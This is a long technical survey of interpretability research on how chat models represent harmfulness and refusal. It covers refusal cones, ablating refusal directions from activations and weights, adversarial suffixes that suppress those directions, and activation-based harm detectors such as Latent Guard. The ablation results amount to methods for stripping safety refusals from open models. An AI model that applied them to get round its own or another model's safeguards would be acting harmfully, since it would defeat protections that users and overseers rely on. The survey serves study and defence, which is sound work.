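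The argument extends to more dimensions. Place the example in a larger space and let the decision still depend only on x₁ + x₂, which means on one axis. Ablating a direction at an angle θ to that axis removes a share cos²θ of a harmful request's sum. To bring the sum from 2 down to 1.5, it has to remove at least a quarter, so any direction within 60 degrees of the axis will do. The squared cosines of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, which leaves room for four perpendicular directions at exactly 60 degrees. Every non-negative combination of those four is at least as close to the axis, so together they span a four-dimensional cone. (Adding them requires a slightly larger multiple than 2.)

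Five perpendicular directions can't all lie within 60 degrees. At best, each sits at about 63 degrees and removes only a fifth of the sum, so ablation fails at the edges of the cone but still works near its middle. Wollschläger and colleagues observed a similar pattern, in which basis vectors at the edges tended to fail first. If harmful requests lay closer to the threshold, five directions would fit. The cone's dimension in this example therefore depends on how far harmful requests exceed the threshold, not on how many things the model represents.

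Several different directions control refusal, so the one Arditi and colleagues found isn't unique. Real models are not linear, and nobody has shown that their cones arise in this way. But they might, so the cones don't help decide between the compression reading and the output reading.

### Perpendicular directions can still affect each other

Wollschläger and colleagues also wanted to know whether different directions work through different mechanisms. Perpendicular directions don't necessarily do so. Ablating one leaves the projection onto the other unchanged at the layer where the ablation takes place, but can change it at later layers. Suppose that a request is represented by (1, 0) and the next layer adds the first coordinate to the second, which gives (1, 1). If the first coordinate is ablated before that layer, the result is (0, 0), so the second coordinate is 0 instead of 1.

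Researchers found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction. They ablated each direction in turn and measured how strongly the other was present in each layer's activations for 128 harmful requests. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter standard, under which two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one leaves the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer considered. This standard covers effects that pass through later, nonlinear steps, but only as far as cosine similarity captures them.

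Most directions are probably not independent, meaning that removing one also affects others. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* removed two-dimensional subspaces fitted to particular categories of harm. In the cases it describes, removing one category's subspace disturbed at least one other category as much as its own. Random subspaces of the same size had effects 24 to 319 times smaller, so the interference comes from what the subspaces contain.

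Wollschläger and colleagues added independence to the goals of the search and found several directions one at a time, each nearly independent of the difference-in-means direction and of those found before it. Each controlled refusal less well than the difference-in-means direction but clearly better than a random vector, and later ones tended to be weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, the effect grew as the researchers ablated more of these directions together, and with four it exceeded that of the difference-in-means direction. Combining difference-in-means directions from different layers did not increase the effect in this way. The researchers conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal.

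That conclusion needs a qualification. In the earlier example, move harmless requests to (0, 1), so that the second coordinate is 1 for every request. The mean difference is now (1, 0). The perpendicular direction (0, 1) distinguishes nothing, but it still controls refusal:

- Ablating it takes a harmful request from (1, 1) to (1, 0), where the sum is 1 and the model answers.
- Ablating it takes a harmless request to (0, 0), and the model answers as before.
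- Adding twice the direction takes a harmless request to (0, 3), and the model refuses.

Two directions can be representationally independent, meaning that ablating either one leaves the projection onto the other unchanged, and still contribute to the same decision. Suppose a model refuses when the sum of its projections onto two directions is high enough, and only the first direction represents harm. The second could be a constant readiness to refuse left by safety training. Ablating both would lower the sum further than ablating one, so a single refusal mechanism could also produce a cumulative effect.

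A search guided only by behaviour could also find directions that the model never uses on its own. As a partial check, Wollschläger and colleagues used an optimiser to find text that, when added after a harmful request, reduces the presence of one of their independent directions. With this text added, the model answered 36% of the requests, about as many as when they ablated the direction directly. Input text can therefore reduce the direction's presence. But the optimiser chose this text partly for its success in getting an answer, so the result is weak evidence about whether the model uses the direction on ordinary requests.

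### Reasoning models and a faster search

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they reply, so the cone search takes a lot of computation. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, proposed a method that takes seconds on a laptop, compared with hours for the cone search, and applied it to four Qwen 3 reasoning models.

The method first trains a flexible classifier f to separate harmful from harmless requests by their activations at the last token. At each activation x, it then computes the gradient ∇f(x), the direction in which the classifier's output changes fastest, and averages over all n activations:

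M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ

The main axes of M are the candidate directions. The method retrains the classifier with M as its measure of distance and repeats the process a few times. A linear probe has the same gradient everywhere, so M would contain only one direction. Further directions appear only if the classifier's boundary between the two groups is curved.

Winninger then removed one, three or five of these directions from each model's weights, and two judge models scored the replies. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model answered.

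| Model | Unaltered | 1 direction | 3 directions | 5 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 20% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 2% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

Removing random directions made no difference in the 8B and 14B models, so general damage doesn't explain the extra answers in the 8B model. In the 1.7B model, removing random directions alone raised the share from 22% to 45%, which makes its row hard to interpret. The difference-in-means direction did no better in the larger models, with 7% at 8B and 6% at 14B.

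Winninger suggests that larger models encode complex behaviours such as refusal in more dimensions. Size can't be the only factor, since one direction was enough for Arditi and colleagues in models of up to 72 billion parameters, and for Wollschläger and colleagues in Qwen 2.5 14B. Qwen 3 may refuse differently. The choice of layers may matter too, because Winninger chose them by how accurately the classifier separated the requests, whereas Arditi and colleagues chose them by their effect on refusal. The difficulty isn't confined to reasoning models. When Reblitz-Richardson removed one direction from a single layer in three ordinary chat models, two stopped refusing, but the refusal rate only halved in the third.

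The later directions are also questionable as refusal directions. When Winninger added them to the activations of Qwen 3 8B, only the first reliably made the model refuse harmless requests. The second did so for some requests but soon made the model produce nonsense, and the rest had little or no effect. Wollschläger and colleagues require that adding a direction causes refusal and removing it prevents refusal, so by their standard these directions don't form a refusal cone. Winninger doesn't know whether the cause is an error in the code or a misunderstanding of the geometry.

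The prompts may account for some of the extra dimensions. Winninger mixed English, French, Chinese and Japanese prompts because the mixture produces activations that span a larger subspace. A classifier trained on it could need several directions to recognise harm across the four languages, even if refusal needed only one.

Qwen 3 is relevant to the output reading because it begins its chain of thought with "Okay" whether or not it will refuse. A refusal direction found just before that point therefore can't merely make an opening "I cannot" more likely. But the edit to the weights also affects every later token, including those where the model eventually refuses. Winninger took activations only from the end of the prompt, not from the chain of thought.

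Winninger considers measurement the most serious limitation. The two judges agreed on 84% of replies, and changing their instructions could change the scores. Judges also struggle with replies that agree to help but contain nothing useful. The 14B model lost accuracy on a general knowledge test after the edits, and Winninger can't explain why.

### Removing directions until no classifier works

In iterative nullspace projection, the experimenter trains a linear classifier to separate harmful from harmless activations, removes the direction it uses, and trains a new classifier on what remains. The experimenter repeats these steps until no classifier does better than chance. The removed directions span a subspace.

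Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *Refusal Beyond a Single Direction*, compared this method with difference-in-means on five open chat models. They either removed the subspace from the activations (nullspace projection) or moved the activations to the opposite side (counterfactual flipping). Flipping suppressed refusal about as well as ablating the difference-in-means direction, and projection was consistently weaker. Using only the leading directions preserved most of the suppression and barely reduced the models' ability to predict ordinary text.

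Removing everything that linear classifiers could find was thus less effective than ablating a single well-chosen direction. Projection left the activations between the harmful and harmless clusters, while flipping moved them into the opposite cluster, which may explain the difference. Suppose that harmful requests sit at 1 on some axis, harmless ones at −1, and the model refuses anything above −0.5. Projection moves a harmful request to 0, where the model still refuses, while flipping moves it to −1, where it answers. In this example, the position of the threshold alone explains the difference. Rocchetti and Ferrara suggest that models encode the absence of a concept differently from its opposite. They call their comparison preliminary and leave the question to later work.

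The number of directions that the procedure removes is probably a poor measure of how many dimensions refusal has. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) reports 22 directions for refusal in Llama 3 8B and 26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, but it also reports 22 and 27 for emoji use, and 22 and 35 for capitalisation. Refusal and emoji use are very unlikely to be about equally complex, so the count must depend largely on something other than the concept.

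*Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (2026) shows that an invertible linear change of coordinates can change how many rounds iterative erasure needs, even though it preserves all the information in the activations. In one constructed case, the procedure removes two or four dimensions in total depending on the coordinates, while the dimension of the concept stays the same. A count of 22 therefore doesn't contradict a single refusal direction. Similarly, a five-dimensional cone doesn't imply five concepts of harm.

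## Harmfulness and refusal read at two different tokens

We can count the directions that control refusal without knowing what they represent. To investigate what they represent, Zhao and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025, revised July 2026) compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last post-instruction token.

They picked these tokens because they noticed that three chat models refused fewer harmful requests without the post-instruction tokens in the prompt.

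| Model | Harmful requests refused, full template | Without post-instruction tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 98% | 81.3% |

They inferred that refusal forms at the template tokens in some cases. Most refusals persisted after the change, so the template can't fully explain refusal.

The clue is also weaker than it looked. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) repeated this step on 18 models and used a judge model to assess the replies. Without the marker for the assistant's turn, many replies were incoherent, neither refusing nor helping. Differences in coherence accounted for 88% of the variation in how far refusals dropped. In Llama 3 8B, the number of harmful requests counted as accepted rose from 39 to 226, but the share of those replies that actually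 complied fell from 88% to 10%, or from about 34 replies to about 23.

### Four groups of requests

Harmfulness and refusal always went together in Arditi and colleagues' prompts. Zhao and colleagues added the two missing combinations:

- harmful requests that the model refused, from AdvBench and JailbreakBench;
- harmless requests that it answered, mostly from Alpaca;
- harmful requests that it answered, many of them from SORRY-Bench, a collection covering 44 kinds of harm;
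- harmless requests that it refused, from XSTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming words in them.

Llama 3 8B, for example, refused to explain how to "strangle options" for profit, an ordinary trading strategy, or how to "sever" employment with a company.

The first two groups supply reference points. At each layer and token, the researchers averaged the activations of each group to get two centres, and scored any other activation x by which centre it was closer to:

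s = cos(x, centre of refused harmful requests) − cos(x, centre of answered harmless requests)

Here cos is the cosine similarity. An activation with similarities of 0.8 and 0.5 scores 0.3, which puts it on the side of the refused harmful requests.

The two centres differ in both harmfulness and refusal, so the score alone doesn't show which one a token represents. But the side on which each mismatched group falls should depend on whether the token represents harmfulness or refusal.

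| Group | Score if the token represents harmfulness | Score if the token represents refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | positive | positive |
| Harmless, answered | negative | negative |
| Harmful, answered | positive | negative |
| Harmless, refused | negative | positive |

The mismatched groups, harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused, were sorted by harmfulness at the last token of the request and by refusal at the last template token. The researchers also tried two earlier tokens of the request and the template tokens before the last one. Both groups were sorted by harmfulness in all three models only at the last token of the request.

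Averaging s over all layers gives each request a harmfulness score, taken at the last token of the request, and a refusal score, taken at the last template token. The harmless requests that Llama 2 7B refused had negative harmfulness scores, so the refusals did not seem to come from misclassifying them as harmful. Many of the harmful requests that it answered had positive harmfulness scores. Some adversarial prompts lower the refusal score but leave the harmfulness score high.

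The harmful requests that the models accepted are a less reliable group than the harmless requests they refused. To find enough accepted harmful requests, Zhao and colleagues removed the post-instruction tokens when they studied the last token of the request. If Mishra and colleagues are right about the effect of removing those tokens, many of these requests received a garbled reply, and the models would normally have refused them. Later tokens can't affect the activation at the last token of the request, so it is the same with or without the post-instruction tokens. An activation that represented a coming refusal would therefore also have put these requests on the positive side. The refused harmless requests don't have this problem, because the researchers identified them with the normal template.

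### Prompts on which models disagree

Mishra and colleagues tested the same claim while avoiding the problem. They kept the full template and relied on differences in what 15 models from four developers refuse.

Take two models, A and B, and keep only the prompts that exactly one of them refused. Let π(A) be the probability that A's score is higher for a random prompt that A refused than for a random prompt that A answered, and define π(B) in the same way for B. Then compute

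Π = π(A) + π(B) − 1

Suppose there are two such prompts: p, which only A refused, and q, which only B refused. If the score measures something about the prompt itself, both models might score p higher. Then π(A) is 1, π(B) is 0 and Π is 0. If each model's score instead follows its own refusals, A scores p higher and B scores q higher, so Π is 1.

With the centres computed as Zhao and colleagues did, the median over 78 pairs of models was 0.04 at the last token of the request and 0.23 at the last template token. For comparison, the model's own probability of opening with a refusal reached 0.45. It falls short of 1 mainly because the refusal labels are noisy on these disputed prompts. (Two models whose labels were mostly wrong there don't count towards the medians.)

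Simply comparing the harmful prompts the model refused with those it answered would have been misleading, because every model refuses worse-looking prompts more often. In that comparison, the score at the last token of the request separates the two groups at 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing, but a classifier that only counts words, with no access to the model, also reaches 0.62. When the researchers compared only prompts that equal numbers of other models had refused, the figure fell to 0.59 at the last token of the request but stayed at 0.76 at the last template token.

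The split holds up, but it also depends on the layer. In roughly the first 40% of the layers, the last template token was as independent of the refusal decision as the last token of the request. The link to refusal appeared around the middle of the network and grew stronger towards the end. The template token also carries information about harm. Linear probes trained there on 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts depended much less on the model's own refusals than the difference between averages did. Refusal is the most prominent contrast at that token, but a classifier with enough labels can still pick up other information.

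Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that the test would miss a readiness to refuse that all the models shared, because this would also give a Π of 0. Every pair of models disagreed on at least 115 of the 1,048 prompts, so their decisions are not identical, but they could still have a common part.

### Two directions that both cause refusals

The clusters show only that a classifier could extract this information. To test whether the models use it, Zhao and colleagues turned the cluster centres into steering directions. The harmfulness direction is the difference in means between harmful and harmless requests at the last token of the request. The refusal direction is the difference in means between refused and answered requests at the last template token.

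Adding either direction can make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3 8B, the harmfulness direction worked best at layer 9, where it raised the refusal rate to 94%, and the refusal direction reached 100% at layer 11. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect than the refusal direction in Llama 2 7B and Qwen2 7B. The researchers suggest that harmfulness influences whether models refuse but isn't always enough by itself to cause refusal.

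The two directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2 7B, or an angle of about 84 degrees. For comparison, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the activations of other requests. It averaged 0.57 for requests that the model refused and −0.14 for those it answered, so 0.1 is low.

This alone would not establish that the model has two concepts. Two nearly perpendicular directions that both cause refusals could also lie in one cone of the kind Wollschläger and colleagues describe, which a single decision can produce.

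The angle also depends on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of Llama 3 8B, *HARC* finds that directions computed in much the same way are most similar around layer 12 and become nearly perpendicular only in the late layers. If the same holds for Llama 3 8B, the harmfulness direction at layer 9 may overlap considerably with the refusal direction, and some of its 94% could come from that overlap. A better test needs a situation in which harmfulness and refusal call for different replies.

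### Asking whether the request could cause harm

Zhao and colleagues built one, which they call the reply inversion task. It works as follows.

1. Take a request and put it in the third person, as something that the user wants to do.
2. Add a question: "Could this user prompt cause harm? Answer 'Certainly' if it could, otherwise 'No'."
3. Without steering, the model should answer "No" for a harmless request and "Certainly" for a harmful one.
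4. Add or subtract one of the directions and see whether the answer changes.

Representing a request as more harmful makes a model more likely to refuse when the prompt is ordinary. When the prompt includes the added question, it makes the model more likely to answer "Certainly", even though that word usually opens a helpful reply.

A toy model shows what to expect if the two directions do different things. Let h be how harmful the language model represents the request to be, and r a push towards negative replies. The language model refuses an ordinary request when h + r is above zero. It answers "Certainly" to the question when h − r is above zero, because a push towards negative replies favours "No". Let h be −1 for a harmless request and 1 for a harmful one, with r at 0 for both.

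| Request | Steering | Ordinary prompt (h + r) | With the question (h − r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | none | −1, answers | −1, "No" |
| Harmless | h raised by 2 | 1, refuses | 1, "Certainly" |
| Harmless | r raised by 2 | 1, refuses | −3, "No" |
| Harmful | none | 1, refuses | 1, "Certainly" |
| Harmful | h lowered by 2 | −1, answers | −1, "No" |
| Harmful | r lowered by 2 | −1, answers | 3, "Certainly" |

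Qwen2 7B's answers to the question matched the last column. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed "No" to "Certainly", and subtracting it from harmful requests changed "Certainly" to "No". Adding the refusal direction to harmless requests generally left the answer at "No", and subtracting it from harmful requests did not produce "No". Subtracting the refusal direction from harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly", which also fits, since h − r is then −1 + 2 = 1. Results were similar for Llama 3 8B and for other questions, such as whether the prompt encourages wrongdoing.

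This is strong evidence that the harmfulness direction represents harmfulness. A weaker copy of the refusal direction would push the answer towards "No", and a push towards agreeable words would make the model refuse ordinary requests less often. The harmfulness direction instead pushes the answer towards "Certainly" and makes the model refuse ordinary requests more often. These two effects are hard to explain under the output reading, but easy to explain if the model uses a representation of harmfulness in both settings.

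We can infer less about the refusal direction, because "No" is both the correct judgement of a harmless request and a negative reply. A commenter on the researchers' LessWrong post about the paper objected that a true refusal would decline to answer the question, whereas "No" answers it. Zhao and colleagues replied that the name "refusal direction" describes what the direction does, and that it may work shallowly, by producing negative words that suit the context. They expected mixed results if the prompt didn't ask for one of two fixed words, since the model might decline in some cases and say something like "No" in others.

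The double meaning could also hide an effect on the model's judgement. For example, if the refusal direction raises r by 2 but also raises h by 0.5, a harmless request gets −0.5 − 2 = −2.5, and the answer is still "No". With harmful requests, lowering r pushes the answer towards "Certainly" and outweighs a small drop in h. The task shows that the refusal direction affects the wording more than the judgement, but not that the judgement stays the same. A question with neutral answers, such as A or B, would separate wording from judgement more cleanly.

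Another weakness is that the wording of the question varied between models. Smaller models sometimes ignored the question and responded to the original request, so the researchers looked for a wording that worked for each model. They asked Llama 3 8B whether complying with the request is harmful, which is closer to asking about refusal.

### Whether the choice of token explains the difference

The harmfulness and refusal directions come from different tokens, which could explain some of the angle between them. Llorente-Saguer found an angle of 73 degrees between two harm directions that differed only in the token they came from. Reblitz-Richardson gives a structural reason for such large angles: the model represents the content of a request at ordinary tokens but determines its reply at the low-dimensional template token. Because content and decision never appear at the same token, the architecture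 favours nearly perpendicular directions. A cosine of 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions is therefore weak evidence that they represent separate concepts.

The objection applies less to comparisons made at a single token. Reblitz-Richardson compared the refusal direction with a direction that separates approving from disapproving moral judgements, both at the template token where the model's reply becomes fixed. The cosines were 0.10 in OLMo 3 7B, 0.08 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.32 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Unrelated directions often have cosines this high at that token, so the comparison found no overlap between refusal and moral judgement, although the Qwen result was borderline and depended on how the activations were scaled. The comparison also used moral judgements of described situations, which are not quite the same as the harmfulness of requests.

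*HARC* makes a similar comparison using activations averaged over the first 32 tokens of the reply. In the reply, the harmfulness direction is the difference between harmful and benign replies, and the refusal direction is the difference between refusals and harmful replies. At layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B, each reply direction was aligned with the prompt direction for the same concept and nearly perpendicular to the prompt direction for the other concept. If position determined the angles, we would expect directions from the same part of the text to resemble each other instead. However, the harmful replies came from the model with its refusal direction ablated, which may make the two refusal directions look more alike than they are. At layer 12, all four directions lay close to a single axis.

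The inversion task avoids the problem in a different way, by testing the directions' effects rather than the angle between them. A change of position could make one direction a poor estimate of the other, but that would weaken the direction's effect, not reverse it. Zhao and colleagues also repeated the task with harm directions from neighbouring tokens. In Qwen2 7B and Llama 3 8B, the harm direction from the last token of the request had the strongest effect on the answer.

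But the steering experiment also varied position. The researchers added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, and the refusal direction to all tokens, including the template tokens where the answer forms. They did this because the refusal direction had almost no effect on Qwen2 7B when they added it only to the earlier tokens, where the harmfulness direction did change the answer. This still shows that the directions differ, but it is a smaller contrast than if they pushed the answer in opposite directions at the same tokens. The comparison also lacks a case where the harmfulness direction is added to every token.

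Zhao and colleagues tested only models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and warned that larger ones might differ. *HARC* has since reported the same geometry in five model families and extended the analysis to models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. Mishra and colleagues tested 15 models with up to 32 billion parameters. But these later studies measured angles and scores. The best evidence that models use the harmfulness direction as a judgement is the inversion task, and that evidence still comes from small models.

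### A detector built on the harmfulness score

If a model represents a request as harmful even when it answers, its activations could serve as a warning. Zhao and colleagues use them this way in a detector called Latent Guard. It computes the two centres from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples and flags a request if its harmfulness score is above zero. This adds almost no computation, because the model already computes these activations.

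They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate 8B model that Meta trained to detect harmful content, on requests that the chat models had handled wrongly. The table shows the share of these requests that each detector classified correctly.

| Chat model | Harmful but answered: Latent Guard | Harmful but answered: Llama Guard 3 | Harmless but refused: Latent Guard | Harmless but refused: Llama Guard 3 |
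|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93.9% | 45.5% | 100% | 84.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.3% | 37.3% | 78.5% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 54.6% | 59.4% | 91.6% | 50.0% |

Latent Guard also caught 75% of the persuasively worded harmful requests that Qwen2 7B had failed to refuse, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. Fine-tuning that made the models answer harmful requests barely changed Latent Guard's scores.

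The second column of the table shows that in Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, the harmfulness score was positive for little more than half of the harmful requests that the models answered. In the other cases, a model may have answered because it didn't represent the request as harmful. The idea that models recognise harm and answer anyway fits Llama 2 7B much better than the two newer models.

The detector did worse on text unlike its examples. On ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, the version based on Qwen2 7B caught 34.0% of unsafe messages and passed 80.1% of safe ones. These figures add up to 114, while random guessing would average 100. The totals were 115 for the Llama 3 8B version, 108 for the Llama 2 7B version, and 140 for Llama Guard 3. On a collection of problematic texts from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version caught only 21.5% of sexual content. After the researchers added about 50 examples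 of the same type to its harmful centre, it caught 94.1%.

That improvement is some evidence against the compression reading. If the model placed all harms in one category, examples of some harms should have been enough to detect the others, but Latent Guard needed examples of the kind it was meant to detect. This may be partly because the directions vary with the type of harm. The OpenAI texts are also often comments rather than requests, so the extra examples may only have helped the detector recognize such comments. The figures cover only harmful texts, so they don't measure how many harmless ones it would have flagged.

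Mishra and colleagues tested Latent Guard on a harder set of 2,248 requests they had collected for their misleading wording, such as harmful requests with a respectable justification and harmless ones with a violent verb. On the scale from 0.5 to 1, Latent Guard's median was 0.62. The word-counting classifier reached 0.75 and did better than Latent Guard in all 15 models. The word-counting classifier had 2,000 training examples per class, but giving Latent Guard as many raised its median only to 0.65. Llama Guard 3 reached 0.81.

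The researchers also tested whether Latent Guard catches harmful prompts that the model fails to refuse. They set its threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as each model refused. At that setting it caught 23% of the harmful prompts, while the models refused 32%. On Llama 3 8B, the only model that both groups tested, Latent Guard caught 34% and the model refused 64%.

The two groups reached different conclusions largely because they used different harmless prompts. With a threshold based on ordinary harmless requests, Mishra and colleagues also found that activation-based detectors flag many harmful prompts that the models answer. But at that threshold, Latent Guard was reacting to unusual wording in general. It also flagged 30% of the reworded harmless prompts, and the models refused only 4.5% of those.

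Reading the same score at the last template token raised the share caught to 44%, which is more than the models refused. But that token comes after the model's decision. The researchers also counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a list, and much of the gain came from refusals that the list missed. When they had a judge model read 135 replies to harmful prompts that had been counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the rest were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals worded differently. For example, when a prompt asked for statistics showing that blonde people are less intelligent, Qwen 3 8B replied that there is no credible evidence for this, which the phrase list counts as an answer.

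Harmfulness and refusal still appear to be separate given these results, but much of what Latent Guard detects at the last token of the request seems to be wording that usually goes with harm, rather than harm itself. In one example, Llama 3 8B was asked for synonyms of "happy" that the user could "murder" in an essay. The model answered, but Latent Guard flagged the request at that token.

The activations contain more than this. A linear probe trained at the last token of the request on 2,000 examples per class ranked harmful prompts correctly even when they came with a persuasive justification. A classifier trained on general-purpose text embeddings of the same examples did clearly worse on those prompts in all 15 comparisons. With this many examples, the probe's direction was far from the simple difference between the class averages, with a median cosine of 0.32. Zhao and colleagues used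 such a difference for steering, so their direction may be a rough estimate of how the model represents harm.

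## Fifty-five kinds of harm and one dominant axis

Latent Guard needed examples of the kind of harm it was meant to detect, which raises the question of how much a model's representations of different harms have in common. Shah and colleagues tried to measure this by finding a separate direction for each of 55 kinds of harm in Llama 3.1 8B, then counting how many dimensions were needed to represent all 55 directions. One dimension was enough in nearly every layer.

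At face value, this supports the compression reading more directly than experiments on refusal do, because the researchers trained their probes to recognise kinds of harm. But the same design could produce a single axis even if the harms had nothing in common, and such probes are very sensitive to wording.

### One probe for each kind of harm

The 55 kinds come from CategoricalHarmfulQA (CatQA), a collection with 11 categories of harm and five subcategories each. They include ransomware, terrorism and human trafficking, but also tax planning, retirement planning and lobbying, where the harm is much less obvious.

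For each kind, the researchers compared 10 harmful prompts with 10 ordinary ones from Alpaca. They recorded the attention output, not the whole residual stream, at every layer and token. Then they trained a linear probe to separate the tokens of harmful prompts from those of harmless ones. Each token took the label of its prompt, so even the word "the" in a question about weapons counted as a harmful example.

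| Where the probes read | Mean accuracy, held-out data | Mean accuracy, new collections |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Residual stream | 0.89 | 0.60 |

The new collections were HarmBench and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and each supplied 100 prompts. The highest of a prompt's 55 scores determined whether it counted as harmful. In most layers, the probes correctly classified the mathematics problems as harmless and made most of their errors on harmful prompts, which they missed especially often in the earliest and latest layers. A result of 0.65 is poor, because guessing would give 0.5 and school mathematics is easy to tell apart from harmful requests.

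The 0.90 is also less impressive than it looks. The researchers held out a tenth of the data for testing. If they split the data by prompt, they tested on only two of the 20 prompts. If they split it by token, the test set included tokens from prompts in the training set.

To count dimensions, they stacked the 55 weight vectors into a matrix and computed its effective rank at 95%. The rank was 1 in every layer except the second-to-last. One axis also dominated in Qwen2 7B, though it held a smaller share.

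Shah and colleagues then checked whether probes for related harms resemble each other. They clustered the probes' weight vectors and compared the clusters with CatQA's own categories, using an index that is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones. The index averaged 0.0003 across layers and never exceeded 0.072. Probes for related harms, such as ransomware and spyware, were apparently no more likely to be grouped together than probes for unrelated ones.

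A large shared component can't have hidden the categories here, because the algorithm depends only on the differences between vectors. Those differences seem to have little to do with kinds of harm and may mostly reflect chance features of the 10 prompts used for each probe.

### How a shared baseline can produce a single axis

The 55 probes may be similar because each one contrasts a kind of harm with the same harmless baseline, the Alpaca prompts. Training moves a probe's weights towards the activations of harmful tokens and away from those of harmless tokens, so the Alpaca prompts contribute a similar term to every probe. In the same way, arrows on a map from Tokyo to 55 European cities all point in nearly the same direction, although the cities lie in every direction from one another.

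To see how large the effect can be, split each probe into a part c that all of them share and a part d_k of its own:

w_k = c + d_k

Suppose the 55 vectors d_k have length one and are perpendicular to each other and to c, so the individual parts share no direction. Let the squared length of c be 20. Each probe then has a squared length of 21, and their squared lengths add up to 55 × 21 = 1,155.

The dot product of two different probes is 20, and that of a probe with itself is 21. The eigenvalues of this table of dot products are the squared singular values of the matrix of probes. One of them is 55 × 20 + 1 = 1,101 and the other 54 are 1. The largest axis therefore holds

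1,101 / 1,155 = 95.3%

of the total, and the effective rank is 1.

Subtracting the average probe from each of the 55 removes c and leaves 54 equal axes. Of these, 51 account for 94.4% of what remains and 52 account for 96.3%, so the effective rank is 52.

| | Share of the largest axis | Effective rank at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Probes as trained | 95.3% | 1 |
| After subtracting the average probe | 1.9% | 52 |

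Shah and colleagues computed the rank without subtracting the average. The example shows that their result could arise from harms that share only a baseline, though not that it did. The singular values would be the same whether the shared part is a real category of harm or something else that distinguishes CatQA's prompts from Alpaca's, such as their usual topics or sentence forms.

Subtracting the average would not show what c represents, because it would remove c in any case. The decisive reanalysis would compare each kind of harm with its own harmless prompts, matched in topic and wording, and count the dimensions again. If one axis still held nearly everything, the harms would have something in common beyond the baseline. If their directions were instead perpendicular and equally long, the largest axis would hold only 1/55 of the total, or about 2%. An easier check would repeat the original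 procedure with 55 harmless topics, such as gardening and chess, in place of the harms. If one axis dominated again, we would have no reason to think that the original axis represents harm.

A classifier can also compare two groups without a baseline. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* does this in Gemma 2 9B for harmful requests and questions about the model itself, to rule out what it calls a "shared-anchor artifact". The classifier separated the two groups perfectly in cross-validation, and neutral prompts fell about halfway between them. The difference between these two kinds of refused request therefore doesn't depend on the baseline. But only one of them is a kind of harm, and the researchers fit the classifier on just 10 prompts of each.

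### Probes that still work after an ablation

Shah and colleagues also removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. Mean accuracy fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. They suggest that each kind of harm may have a more complex, nonlinear representation.

A simpler explanation is that the groups differ along only one direction, which the first probe estimated badly. Suppose that harmful tokens sit at (1, 1) and harmless ones at (0, 0), and that a probe learns the direction (1, 0). Removing it leaves the second coordinate, which separates the groups just as well, so a new probe succeeds. Removing the direction of (1, 1) would have put both groups at the same point. Such errors are likely with 10 prompts for each kind of harm.

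Llorente-Saguer ran the test with a better estimate, removing the full difference between the average harmful and average harmless activations in four small chat models. New classifiers then averaged 0.60 on the scale from 0.5 to 1, and were close to guessing in two of the models. A large drop is expected, because a linear classifier can do little to separate two groups with the same average. The fact that Shah and colleagues' probes still worked is therefore weak evidence that harm takes up many dimensions.

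For the retrained probes, one axis held at least 84% but less than 95% of the total in every layer. These probes also shared a harmless baseline, so a sizeable common part would not be surprising.

### What happens when the axis is removed or pushed

To test whether the model uses these directions, Shah and colleagues changed the attention outputs in five layers and had Llama Guard 3 judge its replies to 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. They also measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

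| Llama 3.1 8B | Safe replies | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| All 55 directions ablated | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Only the dominant axis ablated | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The difference between 0.89 and 0.91 is two replies, which could easily be chance. If the model needed these directions to recognise harmful requests and refuse them, ablating them should have made its replies much less safe, as ablating the refusal direction did in the closely related Llama 3 8B.

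Shah and colleagues read the similar results of their two ablations as support for a single dominant axis, but two interventions that have almost no effect will give similar results whatever the rank of the subspace.

The ablation may also have been too weak to be informative. The MLP steps and all the other layers could still supply the same information. And if the researchers removed the 55 directions one after another, as their formula suggests, they did not remove the whole subspace. For example, if an activation lies in the plane of two directions 25 degrees apart and is perpendicular to the first, ablating the first changes nothing, and ablating the second leaves 91% of the activation's length.

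Steering had a much larger effect. The researchers subtracted a multiple of the dominant axis v and rescaled the result to its original length:

x′ = |x| (x − αv) / |x − αv|

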